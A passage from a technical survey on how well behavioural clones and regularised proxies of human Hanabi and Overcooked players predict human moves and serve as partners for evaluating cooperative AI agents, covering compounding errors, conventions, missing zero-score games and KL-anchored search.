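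More recordings of the same kind do not help in that case. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) illustrates this with a three-state game. One player's first move leads to either the second state or the third, and the recorded players always go to the second. A model can copy them perfectly, but the recordings don't show what they would do in the third. Tang and colleagues prove that a model can match the recorded players in every state they visit and still do badly once one player departs from the usual path, with a loss that grows in proportion to the game's length. Freihaut and colleagues show that for any method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which the error remains even with unlimited data.

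These results are about players who deviate for their own benefit, whereas an AI teammate in a cooperative game gains nothing by exploiting its partner. But training a best response with a clone can also lead to histories that aren't in any recording, and Hu, Wu and colleagues point out that the clone's response to conventions that emerge during this training is "not well defined".

The worst-case ratio also does not account for generalisation, since a good model can handle a new position that resembles familiar ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) makes this precise for games and policies with a linear structure. In that setting, the recordings need to cover the features that describe the situations, which is never harder than covering every situation and is often easier. The Overcooked clones of Carroll and colleagues also use features, but they are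 neural networks, so the paper's theorem does not apply to them directly.

A more practical remedy is to collect human moves in positions that arise when π plays with the proxy. The derivation also works if the proxy makes the early moves and the human the later ones, and the average then runs over games between π and the proxy. Researchers could generate thousands of those games, save some positions and ask people what they would do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses the same idea for training: the learner plays, an expert labels the positions it reaches, and the learner trains again on all the labels so far. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for human models, with new human–AI games for each version of the agent. The number of labels could be a problem. One of the algorithms of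 Freihaut and colleagues needs no coverage by recordings, but the number of expert queries in its guarantee grows as 1/ε⁸, so halving the permitted error multiplies the number of queries by 256.

### How errors compound

Even on the right histories, a small error rate can do a lot of damage, because one mistake can lead to positions in which the model makes more. The standard result is from Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, and Ross and colleagues restate it as follows. An expert performs a task of T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. A learner disagrees with the expert on an average share ε of steps, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

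cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states the result for an expert who always makes the same move in the same state and adds that the extra cost cannot exceed T.

This result applies to a proxy if we treat the tested agent as part of the environment and the human as the expert. The formula is then the score-gap bound with T moves and a score range of T. T is squared because a longer game has more moves that can go wrong and more points to lose after each one. In Hanabi, the bound grows more slowly with game length because the maximum score stays at 25 however long the game lasts.

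Suppose an Overcooked clone mispredicts a completely predictable human on 1% of steps and, after its first error, walks into a counter for the rest of the game. Under teacher forcing its accuracy is 99%, because the test puts it back on the human's path after every mistake. When it plays by itself for 400 steps, it lasts about 97 steps on average before its first error and is useless for the other 303. This example is extreme, but the clones of Carroll and colleagues also got stuck, though less severely.

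Most mistakes are easier to recover from. Ross and colleagues prove a second bound for these cases, in which u is the most that a single wrong move can cost if the expert makes every move after it:

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches, and recorded human games do not provide that rate. For a Hanabi partner with 33 moves and a 1% error rate, the bound on the lost score is 0.33 points if no mistake lowers the score by more than one point. If a mistake can lose the whole game, the bound is again 8.25 points.

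The T² result is a worst case for cloning, and Foster and colleagues show that it is often avoidable for clones that minimise cross-entropy loss, as the Hanabi and Overcooked clones do. If the expert is completely predictable and the same model handles every time step, the number of recordings needed for a given share of the maximum score does not have to grow with the length of the game. If the expert varies, the gap between the clone's score and the expert's shrinks more slowly as recordings accumulate, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. The theorem mainly requires that some setting of the model reproduces the expert exactly. It compares the clone with the expert in the environment where the recordings were made, so it does not cover play with a new teammate.

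### Two ways to read a hint

When players follow different conventions, a *memoryless* model, which receives only the current position, does not meet the condition that it can reproduce the expert. Suppose half of all players always read a certain hint as "play this card" and the other half always read it as "keep this card". A game contains ten such hints, and the team earns a point each time the partner reads one as the agent intended.

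As with the earlier players who always play or always discard, the best forecast without the history gives each reading a 50% chance, for an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 0.69. When a memoryless model plays, it draws a new reading for every hint, so it misreads half of an agent's hints whichever convention the agent uses.

A model that receives the history can do what a person would do and infer the convention from earlier moves:

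P(play | s) = P(play-reader | s) × P(play | play-reader) + P(keep-reader | s) × P(play | keep-reader)

Before the first hint, this forecast is also 50%. The player's first response identifies their group, so the model predicts the other nine readings correctly, for an average accuracy of 95% and a loss of 0.07. If players followed their convention only 90% of the time, the inference would take a little longer. After one card played in response to this hint, the forecast for the next would be 82%, and after two, 89%, close to the limit of 90%.

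When the history model plays, it chooses a reading of the first hint at random. At the next hint, its history includes that choice, so it keeps the same reading. Over many games, half its partnerships follow one convention and half the other, as with real players. This works only if the proxy samples its moves. If 51% of players were play-readers and the proxy always made its most probable move, it would be a play-reader in every game.

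The table gives the expected score with three kinds of partner. The fixed agent always hints by the play convention. The adaptive agent starts with that convention and switches if the partner misreads the first hint. In the last two columns, a third misreading ends the game with a score of zero, much as losing a third life does in Hanabi.

| Partner | Fixed agent | Adaptive agent | Fixed agent, zero after three misreadings | Adaptive agent, zero after three misreadings |
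|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real players, half of each kind | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Memoryless proxy | 5 | 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| History proxy that samples | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | 9.5 |

The memoryless proxy matches the first column only by coincidence. Half the fixed agent's real partners score 10 and half score 0, while the proxy scores around 5 in most games, so the averages agree. The proxy does not capture the benefit of adapting, so the two agents appear equally good even though the adaptive agent is almost twice as good. With the penalty for misreadings, the proxy also makes both agents look very poor.

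The recurrent networks that Hu, Wu and colleagues use in Hanabi can make this kind of inference, at least for conventions that appear in their data. The Overcooked clones have no memory, yet they face the same problem, since cooks in the ring-shaped kitchen can go round either way. The state includes the direction each cook faces, which gives some indication of the cook's current route, but that information is lost when the cook turns to pick up an onion.

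Another fix is to replace the single simulated partner with many, each with its own consistent habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) proves that a suitable collection of simulated partners with different hidden preferences always exists. An adaptive agent that does as well as possible with that collection also scores within any chosen margin of the best achievable score with the real population. The proof does not identify the collection, so researchers still have to guess which preferences people have.

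### Rare decisive moves

Accuracy and loss give every move the same weight, but the third step of the derivation weights each disagreement by its effect on the final score. A few moves in a Hanabi game, such as playing an uncertain card when the team has one life left, can decide most of the result.

If a human always makes the same move in a given situation, a proxy might copy that player perfectly except for one fatal play in every ten games. That is one error in 330 moves, or 99.7% accuracy. If the team would otherwise have scored 20, the error lowers the average score by 2 points per game. The average distance is 1/330, so the score-gap bound allows a difference of 2.5 points, which is unusually close to the actual gap. A second proxy might discard a different useless card from the one the human would choose ten times in every game. It would be only 70% accurate, but its team scores could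 exactly match the human's.

Dizdarević and colleagues' recordings leave out games in which the team lost all its lives, so they cannot be used to test whether a proxy makes fatal plays as often as people do.

Researchers could report accuracy separately for high-stakes positions, such as those with one life left. They could also use simulation to estimate how many points a team is likely to lose from each of a proxy's disagreements with human players. Hu, Wu and colleagues observe that a few steps of simulated play are often enough to reveal a devastating mistake, and they use this to stop their agent from making one. The estimates would depend on the simulated partner that continues the game, but they would be hard to get wrong when a move immediately loses the last life.

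### People who learn from one game to the next

A proxy with a memory of the current game usually starts the next one with an empty history, whereas a person who has played with an agent before starts with some idea of its habits. In the bound, h then depends on all the earlier games with that agent as well as the current one, so no fixed policy that depends only on the current game can match it.

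A proxy that doesn't learn from one game to the next can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose the first agent has familiar habits, and people score 8 with it in every game. The second has an odd but consistent convention, so people score 4 with it in the first game and 10 in each game after that. Over ten games, people total 80 with the first agent and 94 with the second. The proxy never works out the convention, so it totals 80 with the first and 40 with the second.

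Carroll and colleagues name this as a limitation of their clones and propose recurrent networks or an explicit model of how people learn. A recurrent network would have to keep its memory between games, and training it would require each player's games in order. The open Hanabi files do not identify players, so they cannot be used for this training.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of games. Ten games of Hanabi have a combined range of 250 points and about 330 moves per player. An average distance of 0.01 allows a gap of a third of the maximum score in one game, but over ten games it allows more than three times the combined maximum, so the bound no longer rules out any possible gap.

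## Tests on recorded human games

Two large tests of human proxies use Hanabi games from different websites. The first uses games from BoardGameArena, which attracts a broad mix of players, and the second uses games from hanab.live by players who follow the H-Group conventions. Clones trained on either site's two-player games predict about two-thirds of human moves and average 19 to 20 points in self-play. That score is well above the human average on BoardGameArena but well below it on hanab.live. Much of this difference comes from how the clones play and how the datasets treat lost games.

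### The BoardGameArena clone

Hu, Wu and colleagues acquired about 240,000 two-player games, which were all the games on BoardGameArena from a certain period, and did not filter them. They split the games at random into 235,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 4,000 for testing, and trained the clone until its accuracy on the validation games peaked. On the test games, the clone ranked the human's move first 63.63% of the time. Chance has little effect on this result, because even if accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across games, the standard error over 4,000 games would be only 0.3 points.

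The clone averages 19.72 points in self-play, while the people in its training games averaged 15.88. This is surprising because, as Hu, Wu and colleagues note, cloned players often do worse than the average person they learned from. They attribute the clone's higher score to its always playing its most likely move instead of sampling from its probabilities.

Suppose, for example, that people have a 3% chance on every turn of playing a card that doesn't fit, and that these slips are independent. In a game of 66 turns, a team would then lose all three lives about 32% of the time. A clone that learned these probabilities perfectly but always played the most likely move would never slip. It would lose no games this way, yet its accuracy could still be as high as 97%.

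The policy that plays therefore differs from the distribution the researchers trained. The accuracy figure still applies to this policy, but the policy's cross-entropy loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to the human's move on 36% of turns.

Self-play probably widens the gap further, because two copies of a clone interpret every hint the same way, while two strangers on BoardGameArena may not. Scoring a clone that samples its moves would show how much of the 3.84-point advantage comes from each cause. Either way, the advantage is a flaw in an evaluation partner, because agents may score better with the clone than with typical players from the site.

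### From clone to proxy

Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They built four proxies from them, two for each number of players:

1. **Train a clone.** A recurrent network reads a player's history turn by turn and learns to predict the next move. The researchers shuffle the card colours during training so that the network does not treat red differently from blue.
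2. **Select the clones.** After every pass through the data, the clone plays 5,000 games with itself, always choosing its top move. The researchers keep the version with the highest average score. They repeat this with many network settings and take the best two settings for each number of players.
3. **Continue with reinforcement learning.** Each proxy starts as an exact copy of a clone and practises in self-play for five billion time steps. The algorithm, *independent proximal policy optimisation* (IPPO), makes moves more likely if they turn out better than expected and less likely if they turn out worse. It limits the size of each change and treats the other players as part of the environment.
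4. **Penalise departures from the clone.** Throughout this practice, the proxy minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

(1 − λ) × IPPO loss + λ × KL(clone‖proxy)

The *regularisation weight* λ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the proxy close to the clone. It is 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player proxies.

The KL divergence weights each move by the clone's probability, so removing a rare move incurs a much smaller penalty than removing a common one. Suppose the clone gives a disastrous play a probability of 3%. If the proxy cuts this to 0.1% and scales up the other moves in proportion, the penalty is 0.07 nats. Now suppose the clone gives a hint 60% of the time and discards 40% of the time. If the proxy hints only 1% of the time and discards otherwise, the penalty is 2.09 nats, nearly thirty times as much. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove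 occasional blunders with little penalty, but it needs a large gain in score to replace a common human move.

However, the penalty measures distance from the clone, not from people. If the clone gives a high probability to a habit that people don't have, the penalty preserves that habit too.

### Scores on the held-out games

The table shows averages over the two models of each kind, except for the top-k rows, which give the range for the two proxies.

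| Measure on the test games | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Clone accuracy | 67% | 51% |
| Proxy accuracy | 63% | 44% |
| Clone loss | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Proxy loss | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Human move in the proxy's top 2 (two players) or top 3 (three players) | 82% | 71–73% |
| Human move in the proxy's top 4 (two players) or top 6 (three players) | 95% | 87–88% |

Reinforcement learning lowers the proxies' accuracy by 4 percentage points with two players and 7 with three. The lower regularisation weights may be one reason for the larger drop. The three-player clones also played much worse, so there was more for reinforcement learning to change.

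The proxies' loss is higher than the clones' by 0.06 with two players and 0.08 with three. If the published losses include waiting turns, as seems likely from the three-player figures, the increases per real decision are about 0.12 and 0.24. The geometric mean of the probability given to the human's move would then be about 11% lower for the proxies than for the clones with two players, and 21% lower with three. That is still a modest change for agents that have trained for billions of steps without any more human games.

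The hanab.live clones predict moves in two-player games more accurately than the BoardGameArena clone (67% against 64%), although they learned from fewer than half as many games. Hanab.live players share a family of conventions, which probably makes them easier to predict than the mixed public on BoardGameArena, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean the hanab.live clones are better models.

Dizdarević and colleagues take the high top-k figures as a sign that the proxies are human-like. Even by this lenient standard, a two-player proxy's top four moves omit the human's move between one and two times per player in a typical game. A three-player proxy's top six omit it more than twice per player, although each player has only about 19 turns.

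Another limitation of top-k accuracy is that it checks only whether the human's move is among the model's k top-ranked moves, while a partner's quality depends on whether a human would find the model's move plausible. Suppose a proxy's first choice is to play a card that will lose a life, and its second choice is the hint that the human gave. Top-2 accuracy counts this turn as a success. To test whether the proxy's own choices are plausible, researchers could show experienced players its first choice whenever it differs from the recorded move and ask whether they would consider making it.

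### Fewer lost games

In self-play, the proxies do far better than the clones. The last column of the next table gives the average score in games the team survived, calculated by dividing the average score across all games by the share of games that did not end with zero points.

| Model | Average score, clone → proxy | Zero-score games, clone → proxy | Average without zeros, clone → proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
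| Two players, A | 19.6 → 22.6 | 11.4% → 0.10% | 22.1 → 22.6 |
| Two players, B | 19.0 → 23.0 | 17.7% → 0.04% | 23.0 → 23.0 |
| Three players, A | 5.2 → 20.9 | 75.8% → 0.34% | 21.4 → 21.0 |
| Three players, B | 7.3 → 21.2 | 66.0% → 0.20% | 21.5 → 21.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from losing fewer games. When a team of clones survives, it scores about as well as a team of proxies. Selection may explain some of this similarity, because clones are more likely to survive easy deals. But the pattern is what one would expect from a penalty that is small for removing rare blunders and large for replacing common moves.

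The three-player results also show that a model's prediction accuracy can reveal little about how well it plays. The clones predict 51% of human moves but lose about seven in ten games of self-play, while the proxies predict only 44% and lose about one in 370. Under teacher forcing, each prediction starts from the recorded human game, so a clone's errors don't affect later positions as they do in self-play.

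It is unclear whether losing so rarely makes the proxies more human-like, because the hanab.live data do not include how often people lose.

### The missing zeros

None of the 147,621 recorded games ended with a score of zero, and the lowest scores are 1 and 2 points. If one game in a thousand had ended with zero, the dataset would contain about 148 such games. For even a 5% chance of finding none, the true rate would have to be below about one in 49,000, which is hard to believe of any group of Hanabi players.

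Dizdarević and colleagues do not mention a filter in their description of the dataset, but someone may have removed the zero-score games before or after the data was collected. Teams may also have kept their points after losing their third life, as they did in much of the earlier Hanabi research. The shortest two-player game lasted two turns, and no game can end that early under the rules. Somebody must have abandoned it, yet it is in the dataset with at least one point. If abandoned games kept the points already scored, lost games may have too. The published statistics are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

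Under either explanation, there is no human rate to compare with the proxies' 0.04% to 0.34%. The people in the two-player games averaged 23.09 points, about four more than the clones, but most of that gap comes from zero-score games, which the human data do not include. Without those games, the clones average 22.1 and 23.0. Hu, Wu and colleagues kept every game from BoardGameArena, so lost games may partly explain the low human average there.

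The games that Dizdarević and colleagues released to the public also differ from the full dataset in their scores. They average 23.37 points with two players and 23.25 with three, compared with 23.09 and 22.94 in the full dataset, and none scores below 13. In samples of this size, differences of about 0.3 points amount to more than five standard errors, so the released games, which include the validation games, are probably not a simple random sample. If the researchers chose the secret test games in the same way, the test set may contain fewer of the messy games in which people are hardest to predict.

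### Checks beyond prediction

Dizdarević and colleagues support the prediction results with three other checks on games that the proxies play themselves, which can catch faults that teacher forcing hides. Their weakness is that two of them use a standard that comes from the training data.

| Check | Standard of comparison | Independent of the training games? |
|---|---|---|
| Move prediction | Held-out human games | Different games, but from the same site |
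| Behavioural averages | The large human dataset | No |
| Cross-play | Clones of the same players | No |
| Annotated game | The written H-Group conventions | Yes, though the players in the data follow them too |

The researchers calculated two behavioural averages that Canaan and colleagues proposed in 2020, both for the human dataset and for 50,000 proxy games. *Communicativeness* is the share of turns on which a player gives a hint when a token is available. In two-player games it is 0.47 for people and 0.45 and 0.48 for the proxies. In three-player games it is 0.49 for people and 0.47 and 0.46 for the proxies. *Information per play* is the average share of a card's two attributes (colour and rank) that players know when they play it. It is 0.44 for people in two-player games and 0.42 in three-player games, and every proxy is within 0.02 of the human figure.

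Teams that play very differently can have the same averages. A team's information per play is 0.44 if its players know only the colour of 88% of the cards they play and nothing about the rest. It is also 0.44 if they know only the rank of 88% of the cards, or if they know both colour and rank for 44% and neither for the others. Players from these teams could easily misread one another's hints. The averages would therefore show that a proxy had stopped giving hints, but perhaps not that it had changed what its hints mean. Figures for an agent with clearly inhuman conventions would show whether the averages differ between such an agent and a person.

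**Cross-play with clones.** The proxies play well with the clones, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not replace the conventions the clones learned from people. One three-player clone averages 7.19 points with two copies of itself and 18.92 with two proxies. Part of the gain must come from replacing two error-prone players with reliable ones, but a team could hardly average almost 19 points if its members misunderstood each other's hints.

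For comparison, the researchers trained another agent from the same clone with λ set to zero. It averages 3.99 points with copies of itself and 6.93 with two proxies. It is not a very fair control, since an agent that plays so badly with itself would probably do badly with anyone. The researchers' two-player experiments with different values of λ include a better control, an agent that is strong in self-play but coordinates poorly with a clone.

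Cross-play is good evidence that the proxies kept the clones' conventions. It gives no new evidence that the clones modeled people accurately, because each proxy began as a copy of a clone and training penalized it for moving away from that clone. Any error the clones learned from the data would probably persist in the proxies and raise their cross-play scores. Clones trained on a separate group of players would be more independent partners.

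The researchers also checked each move of one two-player game between proxies against the H-Group conventions. They found that 58 of the 66 moves (88%) followed the conventions, and they describe the mistakes as ones a human might make. On turn 2, for example, a proxy gives a hint that resembles a standard way of saving a 2 but also marks two copies of the same card, which the conventions forbid.

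This figure is compatible with a prediction accuracy of 63% because conventions often allow several moves, while prediction accuracy counts only the human's actual move as correct. The annotation is also the only check against a standard independent of the recorded games.

But one game is very little evidence. Even if all 66 moves were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 78% to 94%, and they clearly are not, since three of the eight mistakes come from one player's repeated failure to play the same blue 3. At least eight of the successes are plays of cards the player knew to be playable or discards of cards the player knew to be useless, which most sensible players would make without any special convention.

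A move can also count as a success even though it harms the team. On turn 61, a proxy plays a green 1 because its partner's hint makes the card look like the green 3. The team has already played the green 1 and 2, so under the rules it loses a life. The annotation marks the partner's hint as the mistake and the play as a success. This is fair for a test of conventions, but the percentage doesn't measure how well the proxies communicate.

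The researchers annotated their own agent's game and reported no comparable figure for people. Experienced players could annotate a mix of human and proxy games without knowing which were which. The result would be much more convincing if people also followed the conventions on about 88% of moves and made similar kinds of mistakes.

### What Overcooked clones leave out

In Overcooked, a clone can predict individual moves well and still fail to reproduce the ways in which people divide the work. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, by Yu, Gao and colleagues, compares the clones of Carroll and colleagues with the people they imitate in three kitchens. For each player in each game, the researchers calculated two ratios:

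- **Self-cooking ratio:** the share of the onions in the pots that this player put there.
- **Self-delivery ratio:** the share of the soups that this player delivered.

When each player's pair of ratios is plotted as a point, the clones' points cover only part of the area the human points cover. People share the work in ways the clones never do, at least in these games.

One likely cause is that the clones have no memory, so they mix the habits of different players within a single game. Suppose half of all players put every onion in the pot and the other half leave this to their partners. A memoryless clone might put each onion in the pot with 50% probability. In a game with 30 onions, it would then almost always add between 10 and 20, while each real player would add all 30 or none.

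Yu and colleagues show the result as a scatter plot and give no figure for how much of the human range the clones cover. Some of the difference between the humans and the clones may arise because the human games involve many people, while each kitchen has only one clone to represent them all.

The researchers use the result to explain why their training method has little advantage in tests with clones. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, their agent averages about 107 points with the clone, and an agent from a rival method averages about 110. With a scripted partner that keeps putting dishes on the counters, their agent scores 78.5 and the rival agent 53.0. The explanation favors their method, and the scripted partner isn't human either. Still, two agents that score nearly the same with a clone can score very differently with a partner whose habits the clone lacks.

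### Clones with more varied behaviour

Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, try to preserve this variety with a method called MIMIC. Instead of going directly from the situation to a move, their model first generates a description of how it is trying to behave:

1. A vision-language model, which can process images and text, looks at eight recorded games at a time and writes a phrase about what distinguishes the behaviour in each.
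2. Another program turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. A clone learns to predict moves from the current situation and these numbers together.
4. A separate generator learns to produce suitable numbers from the last few images of a game.

During play, the generator updates the description only at fixed intervals, such as every 50 or 100 time steps. This lets the clone keep to one style for a while, unlike the memoryless cook in the onion example. A researcher can also write the first description by hand to request a certain style.

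Trivedi and colleagues tested MIMIC in three Overcooked kitchens, with one of Carroll and colleagues' human proxies as the partner. They compared it with an ordinary clone with the same kind of network but no descriptions. They also measured the *Wasserstein distance* between each model's actions and those in the training data. This distance is the least change needed to turn one distribution into the other, and it is zero when the two are identical.

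| Kitchen | Team score, ordinary clone → MIMIC | Action distance, ordinary clone → MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 115.8 → 151.8 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Coordination Ring | 113.0 → 121.0 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 215.8 → 227.6 | 0.14 → 0.10 |

MIMIC has the higher team score in all three kitchens, but its actions are closer to the human data in only one. In Cramped Room, the score rises by 36 points while the distance from the human data hardly changes, so the better scores are not evidence of closer imitation. The researchers also chose the timing of the descriptions by searching for the best performance, which favours settings that help the team whether or not they make the model more human-like.

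The action distance is a weak test of imitation. It compares how often the model and the people take each action overall, so a model that presses "interact" as often as people do but at the wrong moments could still score well. In one robot task, the researchers could also compare the states that the models reached, and MIMIC reduced that distance from 0.70 to 0.05. They could not do this for Overcooked because each state has 96 features. A direct comparison with people would use the two ratios of Yu and colleagues and prediction accuracy on held-out games.

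Similarly, a clone trained in one kitchen may be useless in another. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, first train an agent in self-play across many kitchens and then fit it to human recordings. They reason that people usually play closer to perfectly than to randomly, so the model can use the limited human data to learn how people differ from a good player. Dizdarević and colleagues do the two steps in the opposite order. Yang and colleagues judge the models in unfamiliar kitchens by their validation loss and by how closely their scores match those of the players they imitate. They report that the method needs far less human data than ordinary cloning and generalises better. Their user study is simulated, so the claim about better teamwork also rests on artificial players.

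### Language models as predictors

Three papers from 2025 come close to testing how well large language models predict human moves, but each measures something else. The models might seem well suited to the task, since they were trained on a great deal of human writing and perhaps some Hanabi strategy guides.

*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) tests how well four language models predict an expert AI agent's moves in Hanabi. Their top prediction is correct about 54% of the time, and the agent's move is among their top five predictions more than 90% of the time. These figures resemble the results for human proxies, but 54% may be much further from the highest possible accuracy here than it would be for human play. If the agent always makes the same move in the same position, a perfect model could reach 100%.

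*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) uses game scores instead of predictions of human moves. Two small language models, BERT and DistilBERT, score up to 23 out of 25. For any agent, a high score could come from conventions that people do not use.

Dizdarević and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-R1 play 100 games with their proxies in each setting but left the prediction task for future work. In two-player games, adding a description of the H-Group conventions to the prompt raised the model's average score from 5.43 to 9.91. Running the prediction test with and without the description would show whether it also helps the model anticipate what people do. The test would be more informative with newer models, since all the language models in these papers are well behind those available in late 2026. Researchers would also need to check that the recorded games, or discussions of them,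 were not in the models' training data.

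## Prediction and team score compared across simulated agents

On the leaderboard of the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, the entrant that predicts human moves best has the lowest team score, both with two players and with three. In other experiments, prediction and team score improve together. Most of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers compared agents that share a starting point and differ in one setting, or agents that learned to play in quite separate ways.

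### Search that stays close to a clone

The penalty that kept the Hanabi proxies close to their clones has a forerunner in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* by Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021). Their programs use *search*, which means that before each move they simulate how the game could continue and estimate the result of every option. Search makes programs strong, but often in ways that people find hard to follow. Jacob and colleagues therefore combine it with a clone of human play. In Hanabi, the program chooses each move a with probability

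P(a) ∝ anchor(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

Here anchor(a) is the probability the clone gives the move, and Q(a) is the expected final score after it. The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the products to add up to 1. As in the training of the proxies, a larger λ keeps play closer to the clone's, but here λ is measured in points. A ten-point advantage multiplies a move's odds by e, or about 2.7, when λ = 10, and a half-point advantage does the same when λ = 0.5.

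The rule gives the best trade-off between points and imitation if departing from the clone costs λ points per nat of KL divergence. To see this, write P* for the probabilities from the rule and Z for the sum of the products before rescaling. Then for any policy P,

Σₐ P(a) Q(a) − λ KL(P‖anchor) = λ ln Z − λ KL(P‖P*)

Only the last term depends on P, and it disappears when P equals P*.

A made-up position shows what the rule does to a clone that usually plays sensibly but occasionally blunders.

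| Move | Clone | Expected final score | Search with λ = 10 | Search with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 60% | 18 | 64% | 92% |
| Discard | 37% | 17 | 36% | 8% |
| Fatal play | 3% | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |

With λ = 10, the search removes most of the blunder's probability but still follows human habit when choosing between the two sensible moves. With λ = 0.5, a one-point difference in score is enough to override that habit.

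**Chess and Go.** Jacob and colleagues first tried the idea with a standard search method in which another setting serves the same purpose as λ. For chess, they used existing clones, each trained on about 10 million online games from one rating band, and added 50 simulations per move. The best setting raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900 to 1999. For players rated 1100 to 1199, it rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%, with standard errors of about 0.1. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%.

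The same search made the programs much stronger. At some settings they beat the clone in more than 90% of games and still predicted human moves better than it did. A little search probably improves prediction because people look a few moves ahead and the clone does not. Relying too much on the search reversed the gain in prediction. At the weakest anchoring tested, accuracy for the 1900 band was 52.4%, below the clone's.

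These results provide little evidence about conventions, because a chess program can become stronger without sharing any with its opponent. In Hanabi, a move that is better in theory may confuse the partner.

For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues trained a clone on about 236,000 two-player games from BoardGameArena. Before each move, the program simulates 10,000 continuations, using a second network to guess the player's hidden cards and assuming that both players follow the clone from then on. The team scores below are averages over 4,000 games in which both players search independently.

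| λ | Prediction accuracy | Team score, sampled moves | Team score, top move only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (search alone) | 25.3% | 20.23 | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.11 | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.60 | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.63 | 22.93 |
| 10 | About the same as the clone's | 15.23 | 21.98 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 8.81 | 19.72 |

At λ = 10 the program predicts human moves as well as the clone does and scores much higher. At λ = 0.5 it beats unrestricted search on both measures, which is less obvious, since a restriction should normally lower the score. In the simulation, each player's search assumes that the partner plays like the clone. When both players search without restriction, neither plays like the clone, so both searches rely on a false assumption. Keeping both players near the clone makes the assumption roughly true again.

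Scores for teams with only one searching player support this. When players take their top move, adding a second searcher lowers the score by 2.8 points at λ = 0 but raises it by about 0.7 at λ = 0.5. Closeness to human play therefore helps here partly because it gives the two programs a common reference, which a clone of quite different players might also have provided.

The last row matters most for validation because the same model, with the same accuracy, gets two very different team scores. It scores 8.81 if it samples its moves and 19.72 if it always takes the most likely one. The accuracy and the higher score match those of the BoardGameArena clone of Hu, Wu and colleagues, which learned from people who averaged 15.88 points. Neither version reproduces that average, since the clone scores about seven points below it when sampling and nearly four above it when taking the most likely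 move. Always taking the most likely move adds about 11 points, which is more than the clone's whole advantage over the people it learned from.

Jacob and colleagues looked at some of the games and found that many of the clone's mistakes came from sampling unlikely moves, and others from bad moves in the data. The search was especially good at preventing the loss of all three lives, because the estimated scores of good and bad moves are far apart in those situations.

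### A sweep of the regularisation weight

Dizdarević and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on prediction and coordination. They trained a new two-player clone and started eight agents from it. The agents had the same network and each practised for 20 billion steps, so they differed only in the regularisation weight λ. As before, λ is the share of the training objective that goes to staying close to the clone, so it runs from 0 to 1.

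| λ | Test accuracy | Test loss | Perfect games in self-play | Zero-score games in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.327 | 7.385 | 2.9% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.433 | 1.369 | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 0.571 | 0.725 | 27.0% | 0% |
| 0.13 | 0.605 | 0.628 | 32.0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.634 | 0.548 | 36.4% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 0.656 | 0.495 | 31.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.663 | 0.481 | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.70 | 0.668 | 0.469 | 23.3% | 2.3% |
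| Clone | 0.674 | 0.468 | – | – |

All eight agents score higher in self-play than the clone, which averages 19.53. The agent with λ = 0.13 has the highest average, 23.42, and the agents with the smallest and largest λ have the lowest averages of the eight.

The agents with λ = 0 and λ = 0.01 play well with their own copies, but the clone scores far less with either of them than it does with itself. Its score generally goes up when it is paired with the other agents. The λ = 0 agent also scores lower with partners that were more strongly regularised towards the clone. Without enough regularisation, the agents probably developed their own conventions, which work only with partners that share them.

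The two agents that fail with the clone also have the lowest prediction accuracies, at 33% and 43%, while all the others reach at least 57%. Self-play scores would not have revealed the problem, since neither agent lost all its lives in any of 5,000 self-play games.

At the other end of the table, prediction loss is almost no guide to how well an agent plays. The agent with λ = 0.70 is clearly a better player than the clone, yet its test loss is 0.469 against the clone's 0.468, and the order is reversed on the validation games, with 0.464 against 0.466. A difference this small could come from a change of 0.1 nats on one turn in a hundred. If those are the turns on which the clone loses its last life, the change could decide many games.

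From λ = 0.20 upwards, better prediction goes with fewer perfect games and more lost ones. Of the eight agents, the one with λ = 0.70 predicts best, but it loses about one game in 44. It might still be the right choice for a proxy if people lose games at a similar rate, but the recordings contain no lost games to compare with. Dizdarević and colleagues used weights between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies.

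There appears to be only one agent per weight, so small differences between neighbours in the table may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain the large differences. Coordination starts to work somewhere between weights of 0.01 and 0.08, but Dizdarević and colleagues tested no weights in that range. They also found that agents with low weights moved further from the clone as training went on, while those with high weights moved closer. An agent with λ = 0.08 might lose its human conventions if it trained for long enough.

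As in the cross-play check on the proxies, the agents' partner here is the same clone that the penalty pulls them towards. The sweep therefore shows that prediction detects a drift away from the clone's conventions, but it doesn't show that the same drift would cause problems for a human partner.

### The challenge leaderboard

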